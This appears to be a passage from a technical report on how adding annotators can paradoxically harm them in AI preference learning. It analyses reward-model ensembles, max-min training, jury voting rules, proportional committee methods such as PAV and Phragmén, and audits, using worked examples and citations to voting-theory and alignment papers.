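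The argument holds only if the existing terms stay the same, and a common form of the objective changes them. Developers often minimise the average loss per annotator plus a fixed penalty, for instance for large weights. This is equivalent to minimising the total loss plus one copy of the penalty per annotator. Each newcomer therefore adds another copy of the penalty as well as the loss on their own labels, and that loss may rise if the penalty falls by enough. Blank ballots have a similar effect under Monroe's rule.

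Calibration error doesn't look like a total over people, because it compares the ensemble with the share of annotators on each side. But if every annotator labels every pair, minimising it is the same as minimising a total. For one pair, let xᵢ be 1 if annotator i prefers response y and 0 otherwise. Let p be the average of the n labels and p̂ the weight of the reward models that favour y. Then

Σ(p̂ − xᵢ)² = n(p̂ − p)² + np(1 − p).

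The last term doesn't depend on the ensemble, so the best-calibrated ensemble of a given size also has the lowest total squared loss. The guarantee for newcomers therefore applies.

Suppose the three reward models in the developer's example have equal weight and each sides entirely with one camp. The cautious camp starts with 44% of the annotators, which is closer to one third than to two thirds, so calibration gives it one model. After the fifteen newcomers join, the camp has 52% and gets two models.

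Earlier members of the group have no such protection. Suppose an early annotator wants cautious medical advice in short answers, and the chatbot already provides both. The newcomers also want caution but prefer long answers. Retraining can then leave the early annotator worse off by making the answers longer, because the chatbot was already as cautious as they wanted.

The newcomers may not want a lower loss, because the loss measures how well a model predicts their labels, including their mistakes. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, ordinary training on pooled comparisons gives each person the same expected welfare as a lottery that picks a random annotator for each query and follows that person's choice. The main conditions are that people's preferences are linear in fixed features and that the training queries match those the chatbot will face.

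So if all annotators label every query, an annotator who always labels according to their own preferences can't lose by joining, because joining only adds a chance that the lottery picks them. But a careless annotator can lose. Suppose ten people all prefer y, but nine of them choose it 90% of the time and the tenth chooses it only 60% of the time. Adding the tenth person's labels lowers the chance of y from 90% to 87%, which is worse for all ten people even though the new model predicts the tenth person's labels better.

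A response can also win a comparison without appearing more often. If a new annotator adds a single comparison in which y beats z, their loss falls only when the score gap between y and z widens. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, prove that for a broad class of training methods, adding a comparison with a very small weight doesn't shrink this gap. They had first trained six Llama models on comparisons and found that a training step sometimes lowered the preferred response's score. Both scores can fall while the gap widens, as long as z's falls further, and a third response may then benefit.

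According to *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025), most deployed algorithms don't guarantee monotonicity. The paper identifies a class of linear models that do, while still being able to score responses nobody has compared.

### When annotators judge different pairs

In practice, annotators rarely all label the same pairs. The calibration error of Halpern and colleagues weights every pair equally, however many people judged it. When a fifth person labels a pair, each of the first four labels drops from a quarter of that pair's weight to a fifth. This changes the existing terms, so the two inequalities no longer apply.

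This can make a newcomer worse off. Suppose the developer must choose between two reward models, M and M′, using four pairs. The newcomer picks response y on pairs 1, 2 and 3 and doesn't judge pair 4.

| Pair | Labels for y, before | Labels for y, after | M favours | M′ favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | the other response | y |
| 2 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 10 | y | the other response |
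| 3 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 10 | y | the other response |
| 4 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | the other response | y |
| Squared error of M | 1.40 | 1.57 | | |
| Squared error of M′ | 1.62 | 0.97 | | |

The developer chooses M at first and M′ after the newcomer's labels arrive. The newcomer agrees with M on two of the three pairs they judged but with M′ on only one. Their label on pair 1 had a large effect because only one other person had judged that pair, while their labels on pairs 2 and 3 had little effect.

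Counting each label equally restores the guarantee, since a new label then adds a term without changing any others. In this example, M′ would have been the better choice from the start, with 11 wrong predictions against 17. But pairs with more labels then get more weight in the objective, so it no longer measures average calibration across pairs.

Reducing each pair to its majority label, as many developers do, breaks the guarantee even if every annotator judges every pair. Suppose nine annotators judge five pairs, and then two newcomers who agree with each other on every pair join. The original annotators split 5–4 against the newcomers' view on pair 1, mostly share it on pairs 2 and 3, and reject it 8–1 on pairs 4 and 5. Model M shares the newcomers' view on every pair except the first, and model M′ shares it only on the first. M is chosen at first because it contradicts two majority labels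 and M′ contradicts three. The newcomers' votes change only the label on pair 1, so M now contradicts three labels and M′ two. Their votes therefore replace a model that agreed with them on four pairs with one that agrees with them on only one.

Such effects are probably smaller when the developer assigns pairs at random and collects the same number of labels for each. But with few labels per item, random assignment can leave some items with no minority label. *NUTMEG* (2025) simulates datasets in which a minority makes up 10% to 50% of annotators and each item gets 3 to 15 labels. If the minority is 10% of a large pool, about 73% of items get no minority label when each item has three labels, and about 21% get none when each has fifteen. A new minority annotator may therefore strongly influence some pairs and have almost no influence on others.

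Even when no annotators are added, the scores learned in ordinary training can depend on which pairs of responses are in the dataset. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose majority preferences form a cycle.

### Training reward models in stages

Stagewise training has the same weakness as the sequential committee rules. New annotators can change the first reward model, which changes what the later ones have to correct. Recomputing the weights after each addition doesn't solve the problem, as the following example shows.

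Suppose 100 annotators judge two pairs of responses, one about medicine and one about investing, each with a cautious and a direct response. 51 annotators prefer the direct response on both topics, 30 prefer the cautious one on both, and 19 prefer the cautious one only on medicine. The developer has one reward model for each view. The developer first picks the model with the lowest squared calibration error, then adds the one that lowers the error most once the weights are recomputed. Five more annotators then join, all of whom prefer the cautious response on both topics.

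| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who want caution on medicine | 49% | 51.4% |
| Annotators who want caution on investing | 30% | 33.3% |
| First model chosen | direct on both | cautious on medicine only |
| Second model chosen | cautious on both | direct on both |
| Ensemble's weight on caution, medicine | 39.5% | 51.4% |
| Ensemble's weight on caution, investing | 39.5% | 0% |

The ensemble no longer has a model that favors caution on both topics, as the 30 earlier annotators and the five newcomers want. Its average weight on their side falls from 39.5% to 25.7%, and each annotator's squared loss rises from 0.73 to 1.24. The newcomers turned a narrow minority for caution on medicine into a narrow majority, which changed the first pick. The second model then had to represent the annotators who wanted directness on medicine.

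Searching over both models at once would have avoided this. The best-calibrated pair is "direct on both" and "cautious on both" both before and after the newcomers join, and the cautious model's weight rises from 39.5% to 42.4%.

Halpern and colleagues' method might avoid the problem because it trains each new reward model on the remaining error instead of choosing from a fixed list. In the example, if a fourth model were available that was cautious on investing and direct on medicine, the procedure would pick it second, and the newcomers would gain. Stagewise training has no general guarantee against the problem, but it remains to be shown whether newcomers lose in trained ensembles, and how often.

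### Protecting the worst-off group

Max-min training, which maximises the lowest group average, can hurt newcomers even when the developer finds the exact optimum. Suppose there are two groups and two possible chatbot policies, A and B, and newcomers then double the size of group 1.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, original members | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Group 1, newcomers | 0.90 | 0.80 |
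| Group 1, average after they join | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| Group 2 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Lowest group average, before | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Lowest group average, after | 0.55 | 0.625 |

All members of group 1, old and new, prefer A. The developer chooses A before the newcomers join and B afterwards, so every member of group 1 is worse off because the group has grown. This happens because the newcomers score both policies highly, which raises group 1's average and makes group 2 the worst-off group under A.

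If a chatbot can mix the two policies, it uses A all the time before the newcomers join and about 65% of the time afterwards, which makes the two groups' averages equal. The original members' score falls from 0.50 to 0.48 and the newcomers' from 0.90 to 0.86.

The failure comes from averaging within groups. If each person counted as a separate group, a newcomer could lose by joining only when the lowest score was the same before and after. Otherwise, a policy that was worse for the newcomer and didn't raise the lowest score among the existing people couldn't become the new winner.

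The example also assumes that scores are comparable between groups. Bradley–Terry training determines only differences between scores, so a developer must decide what counts as zero for each group. The developer could give the original chatbot's answer a score of zero. If the developer then fits a single reward model to equal numbers of comparisons from the two halves of group 1, the model scores A and B at about 0.69 and 0.62. These scores are close enough to the averages that B still wins. The result could change with a different zero point, even if everyone's choices stayed the same.

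The existing experiments suggest that recruiting from a small group usually helps it, because more labels improve the group's reward model. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) trained a model to write film reviews for a majority who preferred positive reviews and a minority who preferred concise ones. As the minority's share of the data shrank, its reward model had fewer labels to learn from, so max-min training worked less well for it. The minority needed a share of about 20% to come close to parity. Members of each group all had the same preferences in this experiment, so it couldn't show the harm from averaging people with different preferences.

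It may be uncertain which group is worst off. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) studies prompts that aim to raise a classifier's accuracy on its worst group of examples. When the data was randomly resampled, the group with the lowest accuracy stayed lowest in fewer than half of the resamples on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, but in about nine in ten on two other datasets. If the worst-off annotator group is as hard to identify as the one in CivilComments, a few new labels could change which group the training targets for improvement.

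A fixed floor for each person protects newcomers better. Wojtowicz and colleagues study training that maximises total welfare while keeping every individual above a minimum, such as the welfare they would get from random answers. If the old model meets the newcomer's floor, it remains available, and the two inequalities imply that the newcomer doesn't lose. If it doesn't, the new model must meet that floor, so the newcomer gains. This reasoning, which isn't in the paper, requires floors that don't depend on who else takes part. Protecting some people this way can harm others. In the researchers' data, a small number of people whose floors constrained the model accounted for most of the harm that participants did to one another.

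### Giving each favourite its share of the answers

The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* sets how often a chatbot gives each response according to an upper limit on that response's share of first choices. Under this method, a response never becomes less likely when existing annotators rank it higher. But adding new annotators who rank it first can make it less likely, as an example constructed for this report shows.

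| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 80 | y, b, a |
| 10 | b, a, y |
| 10 | a, y, b |
| 10 (new) | y, a, b |

At first, the chatbot gives y 80% of the time and the other two responses 10% each, matching their shares of first choices. After the newcomers join, the share of annotators who rank y first rises to 82%, but the chatbot gives y only 75% of the time. Response a's limit had been low because it lost to b. The newcomers also prefer a to b, which doubles a's support in that contest from 10 annotators to 20, and the extra probability that a receives outweighs the gain for y.

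The 80 annotators who already ranked y first are clearly worse off, because their favourite becomes less likely and their last choice more likely. Whether the newcomers are better or worse off depends on how much they care about getting y compared with avoiding b, because b also becomes slightly less likely.

### When newcomers change the reward models

So far, the list of possible reward models has stayed the same. But a developer who adds annotators usually retrains on their comparisons. The first of the two inequalities can then fail, because M′ may not have existed when the developer chose M.

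Suppose a cautious camp's reward model agrees with the camp's original members on 78% of their choices, and the developer counts agreement of at least 70% as approval. The camp then recruits people who want much more caution, and the developer retrains the model on everyone in the camp. If the new model agrees with the original members on only 68% of their choices, they no longer count as approving it. The camp has grown and still has a model in the ensemble, but half of its members may no longer be represented.

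Newcomers can also improve a rival model. Mukherjee and colleagues learn a set of features from all annotators and then weight them separately for each group, so a newcomer to one group affects every group's model. If the newcomer's comparisons make a rival group's model acceptable to many more people, even a rule that satisfies participation may choose it over the model the newcomer wanted. This would be hard to call unfair, since the improved model serves more people.

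Developers who don't know the groups in advance often find them by clustering, and adding annotators can move the cluster boundaries. Suppose ten annotators are at 0 on a scale of caution, ten are at 4 and four are at 9. With two clusters, k-means, a standard method that minimises squared distances to cluster averages, groups the moderates at 4 with the strongly cautious at 9, and their shared average is about 5.4. If two more people join at 9, the best division groups the moderates with the people at 0 instead, and their shared average becomes 2. The moderates are then further from the average that represents them. The newcomers gain, as the argument about total loss implies.

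Changes like these matter for max-min training too, since moving people between groups changes the group averages even if nobody's preferences have changed.

Despite these risks, adding like-minded annotators may make a person's views easier to learn. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines methods that predict each annotator's judgments separately. These methods worked better for annotators who agreed more with others, but the number of labels an annotator had given made no significant difference. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that someone with an unusual view may gain more from a few like-minded annotators than from labelling more pairs.

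### New cohorts on a jury

The jury in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* avoids some of these problems because its basic reward functions stay fixed and adding a juror doesn't change the other jurors' models. Adding jurors is therefore very close to adding voters, except that jurors rank responses to a prompt and elect only one response.

The result then depends on the voting rule. Plurality and Borda add up points, so a newcomer can change the winner from x to y only by ranking y above x. Under idealised conditions, annotators have the same guarantee in ordinary reward-model training, which ranks responses by Borda score. Instant-runoff voting, the pipeline's main rule, repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-place votes and has no such guarantee. Suppose a jury of 30 considers a cautious, a balanced and a direct response.

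| Jurors | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | cautious, balanced, direct |
| 9 | balanced, direct, cautious |
| 13 | direct, balanced, cautious |

The cautious response is eliminated first, its eight supporters move to the balanced one, and the balanced response wins by 17 to 13. Two more jurors then join with the same ranking as those eight. This gives the cautious response ten first places, so the balanced one is eliminated with nine. Its supporters move to the direct response, which wins by 22 to 10. All ten jurors who ranked the cautious response first get their last choice. Borda and Copeland would have chosen the balanced response both times.

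The two newcomers hurt their second choice, but under instant-runoff voting newcomers can't unseat a response they rank first, because the other responses would still be eliminated in the same order. Holliday (2024), in *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting*, calls this condition positive involvement. *Split Cycle* (2020) notes that Copeland, another rule tested for the jury, fails it. Suppose there are five responses, x wins three of its four head-to-head contests, and no other response wins more than two. Response y beats x by more than two votes and also beats one other response, but loses each of its other two contests by a single vote. If two new jurors rank x first and y second, y wins both of those contests. It then has four wins to x's three, so y replaces the newcomers' favourite as the winner.

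Holliday proves that no ranked rule can combine positive involvement with four other properties. These require the rule to choose any response that beats every other by a majority, never choose one that loses to every other, allow an extra ballot to break any tie, and depend only on the order of the majority margins by size. A developer who wants the jury's choice to respect majority preferences may therefore have to accept more ties or a rule that lets new annotators hurt their favourite response.

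Choosing several responses for each prompt can bring the problem back. The single transferable vote extends instant-runoff voting to several seats. *Single Transferable Vote and Paradoxes of Negative and Positive Involvement* (2024) constructs an election with 4,000 voters and three seats. When eight more voters join and rank one of the winners first, that candidate loses and the candidate they rank last wins a seat.

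The jury's sliding window also removes jurors as new ones arrive. Suppose the jury consists of the last three cohorts of ten people, and from oldest to newest, six, five and four of them want caution. A fourth cohort adds five jurors who want caution, but the oldest cohort leaves, so the total falls from fifteen to fourteen. The cautious group can lose votes this way under any voting rule, even though none of its members changed their minds or chose to leave.

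If the developer draws a smaller jury at random from the pool, chance may matter more than any of this. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman made 200 draws of the mixed three-century jury for each question. On the question about marriage, the most frequent winner under instant-runoff voting won in only 41% of the draws. If the answer changes after a new cohort joins, the change may therefore be due to the draw, and a fair test would have to compare many juries with and without the newcomers.

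## How common are these failures, and what can a designer do about them?

Researchers constructed most of the elections described so far to show what can go wrong. Such failures seem to be uncommon in real elections, affecting a few per cent of them under one widely used step-by-step rule. For a developer with about a hundred annotators, chance differences in who signs up probably matter more than these failures.

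### Counts from real elections

In *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, McCune and Graham-Squire (2023) searched the ballots of 1,079 council elections, 1,049 of which filled more than one seat. The councils use the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates. A candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and the surplus passes at reduced value to the next candidates on those ballots. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and their votes pass to the next candidates on those ballots.

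| Failure | Elections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some voters would have gained by staying away | 39 of 1,079 | 3.6% |
| A winner would have lost if some voters had ranked them higher | 23 of 1,079 | 2.1% |
| A loser would have won if some voters had ranked them lower | 17 of 1,049 | 1.6% |
| A winner would have lost their seat in a larger committee | 9 of 1,049 | 0.9% |

In one Shetland ward in 2017, a single ballot gave the last seat to Westlake instead of Valente, although the voter had ranked Valente second and Westlake fifth. The ballot was one of exactly 299 first choices for Campbell, the number needed for a seat. Westlake beat Valente by 271.12 votes to 268.35. If the voter had stayed at home, Campbell would have started one vote short and taken some of another winner's surplus, most of which would otherwise have gone to Westlake and Valente. Westlake would have lost more votes than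 Valente, and Valente would have won by 270.34 to 270.22.

The 3.6% figure is the share of elections in which at least one set of voters would have gained by abstaining. The chance that a particular set of new voters harms itself is probably much lower, because most sets would not have gained by abstaining. A candidate can also lose a seat without their group losing representation. Of the nine elections in which a larger committee would have excluded a winning candidate, only four would have left that candidate's party with fewer seats.

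The figures for single-seat elections are similar. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (2024) reports two documented no-show failures in 361 mostly American elections. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) finds monotonicity and no-show failures in about 0.5% to 1.1% of elections without a majority candidate.

Simulations can produce very different failure rates. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (2026) places voters and candidates along a line, and one measure of the no-show paradox exceeds 95% with eight to ten candidates. But *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) compared several theoretical models with real elections and found that none closely matched the observed rates of all four paradoxes studied.

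The low Scottish figures may not apply to reward models. Most of those elections had six to eight candidates, whereas a pool of reward models may contain dozens of near-duplicates with almost equal support. McCune and Graham-Squire cite an estimate that a third of extremely close single-seat elections have a monotonicity failure. Annotators who differ mainly in how much caution they want also resemble the simulated voters on a line. Unlike the single transferable vote, sequential PAV and sequential Phragmén never eliminate candidates, so their failure rates could be higher or lower.

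### How easily does an approval committee change?

In *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026) show that adding one approval can replace at most one committee member under ordinary approval voting, but can replace the whole committee under PAV, Chamberlin–Courant, their sequential versions and sequential Phragmén.

This doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, as the construction behind the result for sequential rules shows. With three seats, it has thirteen voters.

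| Voters | Approve |
|---|---|
| 2 | a1, b1 |
| 1 | a1, b2 |
| 1 | a1, b3 |
| 1 | a2, b1 |
| 1 | a3, b1 |
| 3 | a2, b2 |
| 3 | a3, b3 |
| 1 | nobody |

Each candidate has four approvals. If ties are broken alphabetically, sequential PAV elects a1, a2 and a3. If the last voter then approves b1, the winners are b1, b2 and b3. But the other twelve voters each approve one of the a's and one of the b's, so each has one approved member on either committee. The last voter gains an approved member.

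In *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules*, Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2022) simulated elections with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats to see how often committees change in less contrived elections. They generated 200 elections for each setting, then added or removed approvals at random. Ordinary approval voting, sequential PAV and sequential Phragmén gave very similar results, although their worst cases differ greatly. Committees changed more easily when ballots were more varied and when voters approved about 30% of the candidates instead of 10%. The second result is a reason for a developer not to set the approval threshold too low.

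The smallest change in this experiment removed 1% of the approvals or added 1% of the missing ones. When voters approved 10% of the candidates, that meant removing about 10 approvals or adding about 90, at random across the ballots. The results are therefore more relevant to noisy approvals, such as those estimated from only 20 comparisons, than to a few new voters who support particular models.

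Proportional rules did look more fragile with ranked ballots. In *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules*, Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017) swapped neighbouring candidates on random ballots until the committee changed, using elections with 50 voters, ten candidates and three seats. The committee withstood the most swaps when the seats went to the candidates with the highest Borda scores, and it changed sooner under rules designed for diversity or proportionality.

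### Does recruitment matter more?

Suppose 55% of all potential annotators want caution and the rest want directness. The developer recruits 90 at random and uses PAV to choose three reward models, so the camp with more annotators in the sample gets two. The cautious camp has about a one in seven chance of being a minority of the sample, which falls to about 2% with 400 annotators. For a small pool, ordinary sampling error can therefore reverse the result more often than no-show failures occurred in the Scottish elections, even though the Scottish figures count any group that could have gained by not voting.

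A larger sample does not remove the paradox in the same way. In the earlier election with seventeen voters, two newcomers who approved p and q caused q to lose its seat under sequential PAV. If every group were a hundred times larger, 200 newcomers would have the same effect on 1,700 voters.

Recruitment also affects what a single model learns. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They trained versions of seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the answers.

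| Ratings used for training | Quality measured | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals instead of conservatives | emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants | emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women instead of men | toxicity | −0.035 |

In this study, whether the developer kept the annotators' disagreements had a larger effect than who the annotators were. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on majority ratings.

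These experiments replaced one group's ratings with another's, which is a far bigger change than recruiting a few more people. In the developer's example, fifteen newcomers raise the cautious camp's share by eight percentage points. If the effect grows in proportion to a group's share, even the largest difference in the table would shrink to about 0.004. In a committee of three, the same recruitment can shift one of the three places. Both sampling error and voting paradoxes can therefore affect a small ensemble more sharply than a single model trained on pooled ratings.

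The study didn't add annotators to an existing pool, so it can't show whether newcomers ever lose by taking part.

### Search every committee

A developer can protect newcomers by computing PAV exactly instead of filling one seat at a time. Exact computation is NP-hard in general, but small cases are easy. Choosing five models from fifty candidates gives 2,118,760 possible committees. With 105 annotators, scoring them all takes about 222 million ballot lookups, which is well within reach of an ordinary computer.

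There are about 10 billion ways to fill ten places from 50 candidates, and about 17 trillion from 100. Faliszewski and colleagues point to faster methods for finding approximate answers and for elections with special structure. With an approximate answer, newcomers can still lose a little representation.

Even under exact PAV, an existing voter can lose representation when newcomers share only some of their approvals, and a voter can lose representation by approving more candidates. Enlarging the ensemble can still remove a model that was already selected, and retraining can change the candidates. The developer should also fix the tie-breaking order and the approval threshold before seeing the results, since either can change which models are selected.

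### Audit the ensemble, then leave groups out

Whatever rule produced an ensemble, a developer can check whether it underrepresents a group. Dong and Peters note that algorithms can test both PJR+ and EJR+ in polynomial time. For EJR+, the definition leads directly to a simple test:

1. Take a model outside the ensemble and a number ℓ from 1 to k.
2. Count the annotators who approve that model but approve fewer than ℓ models in the ensemble.
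3. If there are at least ℓn/k of them, the ensemble fails.
4. Repeat for every outside model and every ℓ.

With 50 candidates and five places, this takes only 225 counts. An ensemble that passes also satisfies PJR+.

The audit checks one election at a time, so it can't detect a group that would have done better by not voting. In the seventeen-voter election, the committee passes EJR+ both before and after the newcomers' votes make q lose its seat. To detect that loss, the developer has to rerun the selection without the newcomers and compare how many committee members they approve of in each case. In this election, they approve of only one member when their votes are included, but two when they are left out.

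Leaving out one person at a time can miss a failure. If ties are broken alphabetically, removing either newcomer alone changes nothing, because p still wins the first seat. Only removing both gives q its seat back. There are far too many groups to test them all, so the developer has to choose which to check.

Demographic categories may be a poor choice of groups to test. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each of their groups using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. They found values from 0.33 to 0.44, so people in the same category often disagreed. Groups of voters with similar ballots are closer to the camps that a committee is meant to represent. Each batch of recruits is also worth testing, because the developer can compare the results with and without it.

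If the developer trains new reward models for each test, the testing takes much more compute, and chance differences between training runs can be mistaken for an effect of the group. Repeating the training with different random seeds would help to measure those differences. The developer could also leave out random sets of annotators, each the same size as the named group, to check whether leaving out that group has an unusual effect or any similar loss of data would do the same.

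This check detects the problem but doesn't fix it. Using the committee chosen without the group would give its members more approved models, but it might underrepresent someone else, and correcting for one group can undo the correction for another. Switching to exact PAV, where possible, is a more consistent response. Under that rule, leaving out a group can't raise the group's total score, although it may still help some of its members.

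### Use weights instead of whole seats

If the system draws a reward model at random for each request, the developer can weight the models instead of giving each an equal place. The computer scientist Haris Aziz and the economists Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin have studied approval voting over such mixtures under the name "fair mixing".

One way to choose the weights, analysed here with the report's own calculations, is to maximise

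log(u₁) + log(u₂) + ... + log(uₙ),

where uᵢ is the total weight of the models that annotator i approves. This assumes that everyone approves at least one model. The logarithm makes an extra percentage point worth more to people who have little weight on models they approve. With two separate camps, each camp's weight equals its share of the annotators. The cautious camp's weight therefore rises from 44% to 52% when the fifteen newcomers join, with no sudden jump from one seat to two.

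The two inequalities that protect newcomers under PAV apply here too, because the objective is a sum over people. When a single newcomer joins, the total weight of the models they approve can't fall.

The mixture also represents groups in proportion to their size. Moving a small amount of weight from the whole mixture to any model c can't improve the best mixture. Writing this condition out gives

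sum of 1/uᵢ over the annotators who approve c ≤ n.

If s annotators all approve c, the average of 1/uᵢ among them is therefore at most n/s. Their average uᵢ is then at least s/n, so if 20% of the annotators all approve the same model, the total weight on the models each of them approves averages at least 20% across that group.

The best mixture may spread its weight over more models than the developer can run. If the developer limits the mixture to k models, the guarantee for newcomers still holds as long as the developer searches all permitted sets and weights. The guarantee can fail if the developer adds models one at a time, even with the weights recomputed after each addition, as the earlier example of training in stages showed.

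Earlier supporters of a model can still lose representation when new supporters join. In the one-seat election discussed earlier, five voters approve {c, e}, {e}, {e}, {d} and {d}, and then two newcomers each approve {c, d}. The mixture gives e 60% of the weight before they join and 43% afterwards, with the rest going to d both times. The first voter agrees with the newcomers about c, but the models that voter approves get less weight after they join.

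Weights also make sense only if people can accept a mixture. Someone who wants cautious medical advice may not be satisfied with getting it 52% of the time.

### Show annotators why a model was left out

Annotators may find a result easier to accept or challenge if they can see how it represents them. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* proposes explanations based on money. Each selected candidate costs 1, and only voters who approve that candidate can pay. Voters may have money left over, but the supporters of an unselected candidate can't have more than 1 left in total. A voter's budget is what they pay plus what they have left, and it represents how much influence the committee gives them.

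In the developer's example, this method detects an imbalance that the EJR+ audit misses. After recruitment, there are 55 cautious annotators and 50 direct ones, but only one of the three models is cautious. The cautious annotators together pay 1 for that model. If another cautious model is available, they can have at most 1 left over, so their average budget is at most 2/55, or about 0.036. The direct annotators together pay 2 for their two models, so their average budget is at least 2/50, or 0.040. No explanation can therefore give everyone the same budget. Equal budgets are possible with two cautious models and one direct model.

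Budgets also guarantee that the committee satisfies PJR+ if every voter's budget is more than k/n. Lower budgets guarantee a weaker version of PJR+ that applies only to larger groups.

An explanation can show an annotator which models their budget helped to elect and why the supporters of another model didn't have enough budget to elect it. But it describes only the ballots cast, so it can't show what would have happened if someone hadn't voted. In the enlarged seventeen-voter election, sequential Phragmén also drops q after the two newcomers vote. This rule gives every voter the same budget, so its committee always has an explanation with equal budgets. The newcomers would appear to have had a fair share of influence, even though the committee would have included two members they approve of, instead of one, if they hadn't voted.

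The explanations can also be counterintuitive. Under Continuous Phragmén, the paper's main method, a voter's budget can rise relative to other voters' when they stop approving a selected candidate. An annotator who compares explanations before and after withdrawing support from a winner may therefore see their influence appear to grow.
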